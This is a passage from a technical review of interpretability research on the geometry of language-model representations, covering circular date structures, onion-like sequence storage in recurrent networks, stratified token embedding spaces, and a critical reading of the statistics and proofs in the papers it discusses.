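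Dates needed no such repair. The distance between two dates around the year had a correlation of 0.97 with their distance along the loop. Cosine similarity did not follow the calendar for dates far apart, which the theory allows. Colour names followed the order of the colour wheel, but Modell and colleagues call the match in distances only weakly plausible. They had removed outliers, names of pale or very bright colours, and names that referred to things such as fruits and gemstones.

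Both text-embedding results depend on first projecting the data onto a few principal axes. The discarded axes often had clear structure too, which Modell and colleagues attribute to kinds of similarity that their simple metrics leave out. The results therefore show that the representations of dates contain a loop with meaningful distances, alongside other information. The method also requires someone to propose a metric, which is easy for dates and much harder for emotions.

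### Scoring one shape against another

A plot that looks like a circle may also look like a horseshoe. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compare such candidate shapes quantitatively.

The method starts with labelled representations. For dates, the label y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The researcher picks a candidate shape by choosing a formula for the ideal distance between two labels. With δ as the difference between the labels, the formula for a line is δ, which puts the two ends of the year furthest apart. The formula for a circle is

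d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

The formula for the circle is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. It places 31 December next to 1 January and early July on the opposite side. The formula for clusters is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. The other four candidates are a semicircle, logarithmic versions of the line and the semicircle, and a second version of the circle for discrete values.

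Next, the method finds the matrix W that best reproduces the ideal distances when it projects the representations xᵢ into three dimensions. It does this by minimising

Σ ( |W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − dᵢⱼ² )²

over all pairs of examples. It then applies W to examples that it has not used for fitting and calculates the stress,

S = Σ ( |Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A stress of 0 means a perfect fit. The researcher repeats the procedure for each of the seven shapes and picks the one with the lowest stress.

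Tiblias and colleagues applied this to eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people and ended with a question about time, such as who was born first. The table shows which shape fit best for each task.

| What the prompt describes | What the question concerns | Best shape | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Order | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Dates | Season | Clusters | 8 of 8 |
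| Dates | Warm or cold month | Clusters | 4 of 8 |
| Times of day | Most recent event | Circle | 7 of 8 |
| Times of day | Phase of the day | Clusters | 8 of 8 |
| Durations | Which ends first | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| Frequencies | Which happens more often | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 |
| Historical events | Who is oldest | Semicircle | 6 of 8 |

The results are very similar across models and extend the finding well beyond weekdays and months. The shape of a concept also depends partly on the task. In one Llama model, the same dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt when the question was about order, and separate clusters when it was about seasons. The logarithmic lines are less certain because the labels in the dataset were themselves spaced logarithmically, and Tiblias and colleagues warn that this may have produced the effect.

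The shape that scores best can still fit poorly. If the reported scores use natural logarithms, the stress of the circle for times of day was between 0.22 and 0.32, which is a large error. The scores of different shapes were often close, and the researchers had to resample the data 500 times to establish a clear winner for each task.

The linear projection W also limits what a low stress can show. W can discard dimensions, so a loop that winds through four dimensions scores perfectly as a circle if one of its projections is circular. If every date had its own separate direction, W could send each date to any point, and every shape that fits into three dimensions would score perfectly. Shuffling the labels raised the stress sharply, which rules out a pure artefact of fitting, but this control doesn't distinguish a true circle from separate directions. Separate directions would produce close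 scores for the different shapes, so the margin between the shapes matters more than the lowest stress.

Researchers have studied surfaces less than curves. For prompts about cities, a sphere fitted the representations better than a flat map, a cylinder or a version based on distances over the globe. Its stress, where lower is better, was 0.10 to 0.12 in three models, against 0.14 to 0.17 for the flat map. The margin is modest, but if the sphere is the right shape, latitude and longitude would no longer be an example of a separable pair, because a sphere is irreducible for the same reason as a circle.

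Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the models use these structures, by adding random noise to a date's representation in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Noise in just the two dimensions that the method had found reduced the model's accuracy, while noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect until the subspace had about 100 dimensions. The experiment shows that the two dimensions matter, but not that the curve does, because noise destroys position along a line as well as position on a circle.

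Their other argument is that better-fitting shapes went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.51. This held only for the three models that performed above chance. It may also reflect differences between tasks, because sorting dates or times into categories produced both the lowest stress and fairly high accuracy. A model can also have the shape without being able to do the task, as GPT-2 did with weekdays. On the ordering of dates, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had the cleanest circle of all eight models but answered only 36% of questions correctly, about what guessing among three names would give.

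### Sequences stored by magnitude

Every shape so far fits the wider form of the linear hypothesis, in which each concept has its own small subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks that do not fit even this form. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector as its memory. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Their memory vectors held between 48 and 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences without error.

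The linear hypothesis predicts a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. The smallest networks instead used the same directions for every position and marked the position by size. In a toy version that Csordás and colleagues built, the memory after reading a sequence is

h = e₁ + 0.4 e₂ + 0.16 e₃ + …

where e₁ is the vector of the first symbol, e₂ that of the second, and so on. All the later terms together amount to at most two-thirds of the first, so the first symbol dominates and the network outputs it. The network then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts it, which leaves the second symbol dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

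An example with two symbols, a and b, and two positions shows why a linear probe fails. In this example, the symbol vectors are at right angles.

| Sequence | Amount along a | Amount along b | Is the second symbol a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, b | 0 | 1.4 | no |
| b, a | 0.4 | 1 | yes |
| a, b | 1 | 0.4 | no |
| a, a | 1.4 | 0 | yes |

The four points lie on a straight line in the order of the table, and the answer alternates along it, so no threshold on a dot product can recover the second symbol. The linear hypothesis fails here without any curvature, so its failure and curvature are separate matters.

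To test this account, Csordás and colleagues edited the memories of trained networks and checked whether the output changed as intended. In the first test, they searched for a separate subspace for each position and swapped its contents with those from another sequence. In the second, they looked for subspaces that each stored a pair of neighbouring symbols. In the third, they replaced a symbol by adding the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled according to the position. The table gives the share of successful edits.

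| Size of memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled symbol vector | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

For the two smallest sizes, only the edit by magnitude worked. When the researchers prevented the scale from varying properly with position, success for the 64-number networks fell from 87% to 21%. Similarly, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences from a 64-number memory and a small non-linear network recovered 4%, while a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered 97%. So a failed probe, even a non-linear one, is poor evidence that the information is missing.

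An onion representation departs further from the linear hypothesis than a circle does. On a circle of weekdays, linear probes for each day still work, and replacing the contents of one plane changes the day without affecting other concepts. In an onion representation, all positions share the same subspace, so no position has its own. In the toy version, multiplying an edit to the second symbol by 2.5 also turns it into an edit to the first, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, whereas under Olah's version of the hypothesis, a longer vector should mean more of the same concept. Olah had written that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations were not linear in his sense.

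The onion seems to result from a lack of space. Thirty symbols in nine positions would otherwise need close to 300 distinguishable directions, but the onion needs only 30. Networks with more room gave each position its own subspace, although the edit by magnitude worked on them too. The onion also required the networks to receive their own output while repeating the sequence. Without that feedback, 64-number networks learned to store pairs of symbols in linear subspaces.

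These conditions limit how far the result generalizes. It refutes the claim that all networks store everything as directions, but an onion's contents can only be read in order, and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the design behind current language models. They argue that large language models may face a similar pressure because they also pack a huge number of features into relatively few dimensions. This argument is a reason to look for onions in such models, but it is not yet evidence that they contain any.

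## The view that the space is stratified, tested on token embeddings

An early argument for the stratified view starts from words with more than one meaning. A mole can be a birthmark or a spy, so a good vector for "mole" should be close to words for blemishes and to words for espionage, even though these two groups should be far apart. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, imagine an ideal space, assumed to be a manifold, in which every meaning has its own point. Because a real language uses the same word for several meanings, the points for those meanings must be merged. They call this pinching, since it joins distant parts of the manifold at a single point.

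If the space of meanings is a surface, the neighbourhood of "mole" looks like two discs joined at their centres. Removing the shared centre leaves two separate rings, whereas removing the centre of a single disc leaves one, so the neighbourhood cannot be a piece of a plane. For a word with k meanings, removing the shared point leaves k pieces. The argument works in any dimension above one; it fails in dimension one because removing any point from a line already leaves two pieces. The result is a stratified space, with the pinch points in X₀ and everything else in a stratum of higher dimension.

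### A score for the number of meanings

Jakubowski and colleagues trained word vectors on 65 million words of text with fastText, a program that gives each word one fixed vector. They then gave each word a score in four steps:

1. Scale all word vectors to length one and take the word's 50 nearest neighbours, leaving out the word itself.
2. Replace each neighbour with the direction from the word to that neighbour, which places all 50 on a sphere around the word.
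3. Grow a ball around each of the 50 points at the same rate. The 50 separate pieces merge as the balls meet, until only one is left.
4. Record the radius at each of the 49 mergers and add them up.

This is the simplest case of persistent homology, a method that tracks the pieces, holes and cavities of a shape as the balls grow. If the neighbours form two well-separated clusters, those clusters merge late, which raises the score.

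However, the score adds up all the mergers instead of counting only the late ones. It is proportional to the total length of the shortest network of links that connects the 50 points. A word with one meaning can therefore score higher than a word with two if its neighbours lie in many different directions. Jakubowski and colleagues call this part of their method "rather crude".

For 100 words whose meanings human annotators had counted, the score correlated with the count at 0.424, which accounts for about 18% of the variance. For example, "reap" has two meanings and scored 26.7, while "house" has 14 and scored 29.0. For 62,049 words in the dictionary database WordNet, the correlation was only 0.085, or less than 1% of the variance. Jakubowski and colleagues attribute the drop to their small training corpus and to WordNet's very fine distinctions between meanings. Common words tend to have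 more meanings, but the score had almost no correlation with how often a word occurs, so word frequency does not explain the score's correlation with the number of meanings.

The effect of neighbourhood size is harder to explain. With 10 neighbours instead of 50, the correlation for the 100 words vanished, and Jakubowski and colleagues reason that 10 words are too few to cover several meanings. But the WordNet correlation was highest, at 0.122, with 10 neighbours. They also used clusters of neighbours to sort sentences by the meaning of an ambiguous word, and this method came second among those they compared. It used 5,000 neighbours, too many to reveal much about the shape of the space near one point.

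These results are consistent with pinching, but they are also consistent with a simpler account in which words with many uses have more varied neighbours and no parts of the space are glued together. Training could also leave "mole" in the gap between its two groups of neighbours, without touching either group.

The argument applies equally to a language model's token embeddings. Jakubowski and colleagues expected a weaker effect in vectors that depend on context.

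### Counting neighbours

Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, looked for strata in token tables by using volume growth curves. They chose a token and counted the tokens within distance r of it. If tokens are spread evenly over a flat space of dimension d, the count is

N(r) = C rᵈ, so log N(r) = log C + d log r

Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a surface. On logarithmic axes, the curve of count against radius is a straight line with slope d.

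Curvature bends the curve slightly. On a curved manifold, the volume within a small radius is approximately

K rᵈ (1 − R r² / 6(d + 2))

where R is the scalar curvature, an average of the curvature in all directions. If R is negative, the volume grows faster than in flat space. Robinson and colleagues fitted the slope first and then estimated R from what was left over.

In GPT-2, the median dimension was 15.8 for tokens that contain a digit and 498 for all others. The two medians were 6.8 and 10.5 in Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, and 2.8 and 5.6 in Mistral 7B. However, Llemma has only 44 tokens with digits and Mistral only 31. The estimated curvature was negative in all three models. Robinson and colleagues concluded from the spread of dimensions and the bends in many curves that each token space is a stratified manifold.

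A slope of 498 corresponds to a very thin shell, in which the count rises a hundredfold when the radius grows by less than 1% (a factor of 100^(1/498)). The estimate also depends on which part of the curve the researcher fits. Robinson and colleagues used a band in the middle and warn that the best choice "depends delicately" on the curves.

Their later work, described below, gives each token two slopes. GPT-2 has a median slope of 389 at smaller radii and 14 at larger radii, while Mistral has 48 and 6. The single figure from 2024 is therefore close to the small-radius slope for GPT-2 and to the large-radius slope for Mistral. Much of the apparent difference between the two models may come from the choice of range of radii.

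### A noisy line and a corridor

A bend in a growth curve does not by itself reveal strata, because noise produces one too. Suppose the tokens really lie along a line, but noise scatters them sideways by up to 1 unit, so that they fill a long strip 2 units wide. For a token on the centre line, the area of the strip within radius r is πr² as long as r is at most 1. Beyond that, the disc sticks out on both sides, and the area inside the strip is

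2√(r² − 1) + 2r² arcsin(1/r)

| Radius | Area within the radius | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | – |
| 1 | 3.14 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.65 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 15.83 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 31.92 | 1.01 |

At short range, a point can move along the strip or across it, but at long range the width hardly matters and the strip behaves like a line.

Robinson and colleagues used this example in their 2025 paper on the manifold hypothesis to motivate a weaker null hypothesis (the assumption a statistical test tries to reject), namely that the space is a fibre bundle. A fibre bundle consists of a base space, here the line, with a space called a fibre attached at each point, here the short segment across the strip. All the fibres must have the same dimension. In general, the slope starts at the dimension of the whole space, which is 2 for the strip, and falls to the dimension of the base,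 which is 1 for the strip and can never be larger than that of the whole space. A fall in slope is therefore compatible with a fibre bundle.

A rise in the slope is inconsistent with a fibre bundle. For a token in the corridor attached to Curry and Speranzon's room, the count grows in proportion to the radius r until r reaches the room. Beyond that, the room's area adds a term that grows roughly with the square of the extra distance, so the slope rises from 1 towards 2. Because the corridor is a line and the room has area, no single type of fibre fits both.

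A pinched word can also make the slope rise. If "mole" joined a region of dimension a to a region of higher dimension b, the number of tokens within radius r of it would be Arᵃ + Brᵇ, and the slope would climb from a to b as r grew. But if a equals b, the test misses the pinch, just as it would miss the spine of an open book. Jakubowski's score and the volume growth test therefore test for different signs of polysemy.

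The 2025 test applies these rules to every token. A significant change of slope in either direction rejects the manifold hypothesis, and a significant rise also rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis, at smaller or larger radii. In GPT-2, the curve for "#" is nearly straight, with a slope of about 53. The curve for "¢" bends at a distance of about 3.9, and the curve for "$" bends at 3.8 and again, upwards, at 4.0. These examples only illustrate the method, because none of the three tokens passes the paper's significance threshold.

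Both rules hold only at radii below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting the curves of a random sample of tokens. If their estimate is too high, the test can reject a smooth space. The theorem behind the test also gives only upper limits on growth, which do not force the slope to fall, so the rule against a rising slope is reasonable but unproven.

### About one token in a thousand

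Robinson and colleagues tested four models and rejected a hypothesis for a token when the p-value was below 0.001. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a slope change at least as large as the one observed. The fourth column below shows how many rejections to expect by chance alone, with one test per token and no correction for the number of tests.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold hypothesis rejected | Expected by chance | Fibre bundle rejected (smaller / larger radii) | Median slope (smaller / larger radii) |
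|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The manifold hypothesis is rejected for about one token in a thousand, which is close to the rate expected by chance without correction for multiple testing, so it matters a great deal whether the paper makes that correction. Robinson and colleagues say that the smallest p-values in their summary account for multiple testing, but they do not name a procedure. For GPT-2, the smallest p-value in both the summary and the token-by-token list is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the whole list seems to be corrected in the same way.

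The listed p-values look more like uncorrected values than corrected ones. In GPT-2, 24 of the 68 p-values lie between 0.0005 and 0.001, where about 25 would be expected by chance. The other 44 are below 0.0005, where about 25 would also be expected. This suggests a mixture of false alarms and real departures from the hypothesis. The comparison is rough because tokens share neighbours, so their tests are not independent.

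If the values are uncorrected, the strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tokens. At a threshold of 0.05, seven of the 195 rejections survive:

- GPT-2: "Xan" and "chemist"
- Llemma: "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token
- Mistral: "CV"
- Pythia: "psychotic"

At least one rejection would remain in each of the four models, so the manifold hypothesis with the assumed reach would still fail in all of them. The only remaining evidence against a fibre bundle would be the token "Xan" in GPT-2. If the published values already include a correction for the number of tokens, all 195 rejections stand.

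According to Robinson and colleagues, Llemma and Mistral have the same set of tokens, yet no legible token appears on both models' lists of rejections. They attribute the difference to how each model was trained. But two lists of false positives would also have little overlap, and if ambiguity in the language caused the singularities, the same words should tend to appear in both models.

As examples of polysemy, Robinson and colleagues point out that "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and that the fragment "aunder" can become "launder", which can apply to clothes or money. Their list of tokens flagged by the fibre bundle test also includes "Malaysian", "nuance" and "Thankfully". Many English words have several uses, so a few examples cannot show that flagged tokens have more meanings than others. Showing that would require a comparison with unflagged tokens, like the correlation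 with annotators' counts that Jakubowski and colleagues calculated.

Robinson and colleagues also plotted the neighbourhood of "ember" in Mistral along its first three principal components. In the plot, "ember" appears at the tip of a cusp and "ly" at a pinch point. Their poster labels the two sides of that pinch as adverbial suffixes and other word parts, which fits the polysemy account. However, the plot keeps only three of 4,096 dimensions, and projecting a smooth shape can create cusps and crossings that the original lacks.

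### The spread of local dimensions

The paper also argues, independently of these p-values, that the local dimension varies too much from token to token for the whole table to come from one manifold. At smaller radii in GPT-2, a quarter of tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and a quarter have 531 or more. The histogram of estimated dimensions has three peaks, which the poster describes, from low to high dimension, as numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions; single English words; and mostly word fragments.

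This grouping is better evidence than the rejections of individual tokens. Random errors in the estimates would not separate weekdays from word fragments, although differences in token density might. Llemma's estimates are less convincing because all three quartiles at smaller radii are exactly 4,096, the number of coordinates in each vector. That looks more like a limit imposed by the calculation than a measurement.

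Dimension can vary across token embeddings without any singularities. If the weekdays lie on a curve and the word fragments fill a separate, high-dimensional region, each set is a manifold, and no path within the space connects the two. Together they fail to be a manifold only in that they don't share one fixed dimension. Some of the variation may be of this kind, since Robinson and colleagues found in 2024 that nearly half the tokens containing digits in Llemma and Mistral were isolated from all other tokens.

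The low rate of rejections is also surprising given the typical slopes. If the median slope in GPT-2 falls from 389 to 14, a test that rejects any change of slope should reject nearly every token. The test counts only changes within the estimated reach, which may explain why it rejects only 68. If so, the choice of reach strongly affects how widespread the irregularities seem.

### Whether context removes singularities

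Robinson and colleagues offer a proof that longer prompts cannot permanently remove singularities. This is their reply to the natural objection that context resolves ambiguity, as when a sentence about espionage makes clear which meaning of "mole" is intended.

Let T be the token space and Tʷ the space of sequences of w tokens. The proof relies on Lemma 1, which states that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is a manifold. Suppose T is not a manifold but Tʷ⁻¹ is. If Tʷ = Tʷ⁻¹ × T were also a manifold, the lemma would make T a manifold, a contradiction. So at most every other prompt length could be free of singularities.

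The lemma is false as stated. In the 1950s R. H. Bing constructed the "dogbone space", which is not a manifold, and showed that its product with a line is flat four-dimensional space. The proof projects X × Y smoothly onto Y and concludes that Y is a manifold. But the projection can be smooth in the required sense only if Y is already a manifold, so the proof assumes what it sets out to show.

The conclusion still holds if the local dimension varies. Suppose T looks like flat space of dimension a near one token and of a different dimension b near another. Then Tʷ has dimension wa near the sequence that repeats the first token w times, and dimension wb near the sequence that repeats the second. GPT-2's lower and upper quartiles for local dimension are 20 and 531, so the space of ten-token prompts would have regions of dimension 200 and 5,310. If T is connected, so is Tʷ, and a connected manifold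 has only one dimension. Tʷ therefore cannot be a manifold for any prompt length, which is a stronger result than the lemma was meant to give.

Pinch points and the spines of open books also remain singular when a product is taken with another space. Topologists can detect both by counting the pieces and holes around a point after removing it, and taking a product cannot return these counts to their ordinary values. This argument does not apply to the dogbone space, because its singular points have the same counts as points in flat space.

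The claim that still holds is about all possible sequences of table rows, before the model has processed them. Attention can separate the two meanings of "mole", as it does the two uses of "bank", whether or not the space of all prompts has singularities.

### From the token table to the output

Robinson and his co-authors use a result from a companion paper, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), to show that the shape of the embedding table carries over to the model's output. In that paper, Robinson, Dey and Kushner vary only the last token of a prompt. For each choice of that token, they record several probabilities at each of m positions in the model's response. These probabilities give every token a new list of coordinates based only on the model's behaviour.

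They prove that if the tokens lie in a manifold of dimension d and the recorded list has more than 2d numbers, a typical smooth model produces an embedding, which gives no two points of the manifold the same coordinates and preserves the manifold's topology. The result also requires that the response have no more positions than the prompt window. The factor of 2 comes from counting pairs. Two points that each move in d dimensions have 2d degrees of freedom between them, and making their coordinates agree imposes one condition per recorded number. With more than 2d conditions, two different points are not expected to share the same coordinates.

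They tried this on Llemma, recording the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions, which gave 90 numbers for each of the 32,016 tokens. They took d to be at most 28, so 90 was well above the required 56. The local dimensions estimated from these numbers roughly matched the large-radius dimensions of the token table, with a median near 10. Tokens that were isolated in the table also had lower dimensions in the recovered data. This is evidence that some structure of the table affects what the model writes.

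But the bends in the growth curves, which Robinson and colleagues treat as signs of strata, were not clearly visible in the recovered data. The researchers could assign only one dimension to each token. The small-radius structure, which they think is mostly noise, had little effect on the responses. Their experiment therefore confirms that dimensions carry over to the recovered data, but not that singularities do.

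Theorem 2 of Robinson and colleagues extends the result to prompts in which all w tokens vary. The dimension of the input becomes wd, and m output tokens provide mℓ numbers, where ℓ is the length of each vector. The conditions are

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w

For Mistral, w and ℓ are both 4,096, and Robinson and colleagues take d to be 48, the median slope at smaller radii. Then 2wd/ℓ = 96, so m must be at least 97. This is far below 4,096, so both conditions hold. A typical model with these dimensions would therefore carry any singularities in the space of prompts into 97 tokens of output. If only one token varies, the companion theorem requires 4,096m to exceed 96, so the full set of scores for a single output token is enough.

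GPT-2 narrowly fails on its small-radius median, because it would need 1,038 output tokens and its window holds 1,024. Llemma would need 8,193, about twice what its window holds. All four models pass with the large-radius slopes, which are much lower.

However, the median is too low a value for d. The manifold of dimension d has to contain the whole token space, so d must be at least as large as the highest local dimension, and half the tokens are above the median. The minimum output of 97 tokens is therefore not reliable. Using Mistral's upper quartile of 220 instead raises it to 441. Mistral probably still meets the conditions, since they fail only if d reaches 2,048.

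The theorem covers "typical" smooth functions, meaning most of them in a precise topological sense, but training selects one particular function for a purpose. If it is useful to treat two spellings of a word identically, training may push the network towards the kind of coincidence that a typical function avoids. The theorem also concerns the continuous space from which the tokens supposedly come. For the actual finite list of tokens, preserving the topology only means that different tokens produce different outputs.

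### An untested prediction

In their NeurIPS conference abstract, Robinson and colleagues predict that when two prompts have the same meaning, one that contains a flagged token will probably get a less stable response. They add in their poster that neither longer contexts nor fine-tuning (further training on new data) will resolve the instability, and that irregular tokens may explain "glitch tokens", which trigger strange behaviour in language models.

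None of this follows from Theorem 2. An embedding preserves topology but need not preserve distances, whereas instability means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged is an embedding that preserves every singularity without amplifying any change in the input. To infer instability from singularities, one would have to show that the model stretches distances more near flagged tokens than elsewhere. Fine-tuning can change the token table itself, which the theorem takes as given.

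Robinson and colleagues did not test their prediction about how irregular tokens affect the variability of a model's responses, leaving it to future experiments. One could take pairs of paraphrased prompts that differ in a single word, flagged in one and unflagged but equally common in the other, and compare how much the model's answers vary. This would first require a reliable list of flagged tokens. If the published p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, chance alone would account for about 32 of Llemma's 33 flagged tokens, and the experiment would mostly compare ordinary tokens with each other.

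## Strata in text representations, game-playing agents and images

A token table exists before a model processes any text, so strata in the table would not imply that the representations of whole texts also have strata. Researchers have looked for strata in the last layer of language models, in the early layers of networks that play games, and in collections of images. They have often found that the estimated dimension differs between groups of inputs. It is much less clear whether the groups join anywhere, which they would have to do to create a singularity.

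### Six sources of text, five strata

Li and Sarwate conjecture that texts of different kinds occupy pieces of different dimension. To test this on their 3,000 reviews, tweets and news articles, they used a mixture of experts, a set of small models with a gate that weights each one according to the input. Each of their seven experts had a dictionary of 32 learned directions and rebuilt a last-layer representation from 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 or all 32 of them, depending on the expert. The gate took the dot product of the representation with a learned key for each expert and turned the seven results into weights that sum to one.

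They then sorted the texts into five strata. For each stratum, they gave the number of PCA axes that capture 75% of the variance and, in brackets below, the average number of directions that the experts used, weighted by the gate.

| Stratum | RoBERTa | Llama-3.2-1B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 (20.7) | 2 (18.4) | 4 (21.0) |
| 1 | 11 (20.2) | 16 (18.6) | 9 (17.0) |
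| 2 | 10 (19.7) | 4 (11.7) | 3 (21.3) |
| 3 | 13 (20.5) | 16 (19.1) | 12 (20.4) |
| 4 | 5 (19.5) | 13 (17.1) | 8 (22.9) |

Texts from similar sources tended to share a stratum. Li and Sarwate conclude that the space consists of pieces of different dimensions rather than one smooth manifold.

The design is too weak to support that conclusion. Li and Sarwate fixed the number of strata at five to make the analysis easier, so the number is not a finding. Six clusters of text representations with different spreads could produce a similar table even if none of them touched. The sources also differ in several ways, including length, since the IMDB film reviews are long and the Stanford ones are single sentences. Running the same procedure on texts of equal length from one source would be a useful control.

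The PCA count is higher than the local dimension for a circle, but it can be much lower for other clouds. If two axes of a cloud each account for 38% of the variance and the remaining 24% is spread over 1,000 other axes, the count is 2, even though a point in the cloud can move in 1,002 independent directions.

The number of directions the experts use was meant to be a second measure of complexity, but it gives little support to the PCA counts. A gate that ignored the text and weighted all seven experts equally would give an average of 20 directions. In RoBERTa, every stratum is within 0.7 of 20, although both measures rank the strata in the same order. In Llama, the strata with PCA counts of 2 and 16 use almost the same number of directions, and in the DeepSeek model the stratum with a count of 3 uses more than the one with a count of 9. Li and Sarwate describe no penalty for using more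 directions, so there is no particular reason for a simple text to end up with a sparse expert.

Even a real difference in dimension between kinds of text would be compatible with a sparse sum of directions.

### Regions, repeated words and a single manifold

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the space at a much larger scale, into up to 32,000 regions. They used 100 million representations from each layer they studied in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region has a centre and a flat subspace around it, so the method describes a representation by its region and its offset from the centre. Some regions covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts, and others covered a theme such as films. Neighbouring regions together often covered a broader theme.

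Shafran and colleagues gave every region ten dimensions to keep the training manageable, so their regions can't show a change of dimension. Their results don't depend on one. Flat patches of equal dimension can cover a single curved manifold, as small flat tiles can cover a dome, so finding distinct regions doesn't show that there are strata.

Comparisons of dimension between kinds of text also depend on which words the sample contains. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took 10,000 representations of nouns and 10,000 of prepositions from Qwen3-8B, each taken at the last word of a passage. Nouns had the higher estimated dimension at nearly every layer. But the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class, with 400 occurrences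 of each word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

They attribute this to representations of the same word clustering together. If a word occurs more often in the sample than the number of neighbours the estimator examines, all of those neighbours can be the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's representation varies with context. If it occurs less often, the neighbours must include other words, and the estimate describes how different words are spread out. With 10,000 samples and 128 neighbours, the estimate begins to shift from the first case to the second at about 78 different words. Tweets and news articles end in different mixes of words, so a fair comparison of their dimensions would need similar matching.

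*Less is More* (2025) looks for changes of dimension in running text more directly. It pools token representations from one layer, removes duplicates, draws a random subset and estimates the dimension around each token from its nearest neighbours. This method does not require choosing the number of strata in advance.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the hidden states of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models lie on a smooth manifold of low curvature, with a dimension of about 15 to 22, far below the 768 to 2,048 coordinates available. This conclusion is the opposite of Li and Sarwate's, but the two results don't directly conflict, because a single dimension for the whole cloud of hidden states can't show whether the dimension varies within it.

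### An agent among spotlights

Curry, Lagasse and colleagues applied the volume growth method to a game-playing network in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025). The agent moves around a room, collects two coins and avoids moving spotlights. It gains 1 point for each coin and loses 0.005 for every step, plus a further 0.05 for each step in a spotlight. The network turns each 84-by-84-pixel image of the room into a single token, a vector of 256 numbers, which two transformer blocks then process. They ran 250 games of about 18 steps each, which gave about 4,500 data points.

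Nearly all the estimated dimensions were between 6 and 21, in four clusters: 6–8, 9–10, 11–13 and 14–21. The estimates reached 45 when Curry and colleagues fixed the range of distances instead of the range of neighbour counts. They also looked at 20 random images from each cluster. Images with low dimensions mostly came from the start of a game or showed few spotlights, while those with high dimensions were often full of spotlights.

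Curry and colleagues also plotted the growth curves of eight images. In four of them the slope fell and then rose, and a rise in slope is inconsistent with a fibre bundle. They judged this from the plots, without the significance test that Robinson and colleagues had applied to the token table.

The study also tracks the dimension through two example games. It stayed low while the agent pursued one sub-strategy, such as heading for a coin, and rose around the time the agent collected one. In the first game it peaked at step 12, when a second spotlight came into view and the agent could either continue towards the coin or avoid the light. The agent kept heading for the coin and collected it at step 16. Curry and colleagues suggest that dimension rises where strata meet, because the agent has several possible courses of action there.

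Two games are too few to establish this pattern. The researchers also inferred the agent's indecision from its movements, although they could have measured how evenly the network spread probability across the possible actions. A simpler explanation is that images with more spotlights can vary in more ways, since each spotlight has two coordinates and so adds at least two degrees of freedom to the image, whatever the agent has learned. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one, or with the raw images, would help distinguish these explanations.

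In the second game, the dimension fell when two of four spotlights merged. Curry and colleagues connect this with the space of possible positions for several points in a plane, but that example doesn't explain why the dimension should fall. For four points, the space has eight dimensions, and the arrangements in which two particular points coincide form a six-dimensional subset. Arrangements in which those two points are slightly apart lie arbitrarily close to that subset, so the volume of a small ball around a point in the subset still grows with the eighth power of its radius. The paper's definition of local dimension also gives 8, because it takes the highest dimension among the strata that reach the point.

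### Which growth curves a stratified space can have

Curry and colleagues also prove that if a curve on logarithmic axes consists of straight segments with positive whole-number slopes, followed by a flat end, then some stratified space contains a point with exactly that growth curve.

The proof builds the space from half-discs, one for each slope. A half-disc of dimension 1 is a line segment, and one of dimension 2 is half of an ordinary disc. The proof glues the top of each half-disc to the centre of the next one's flat side. A ball growing from the centre of the first half-disc fills it, reaches the join, and starts to fill the second.

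With ordinary length and area, however, this construction does not give the required curve. For slopes of 1 and then 2, with a first segment of length 1, the volume within radius r is

V(r) = r for r ≤ 1, and V(r) = 1 + (π/2)(r − 1)² for r > 1

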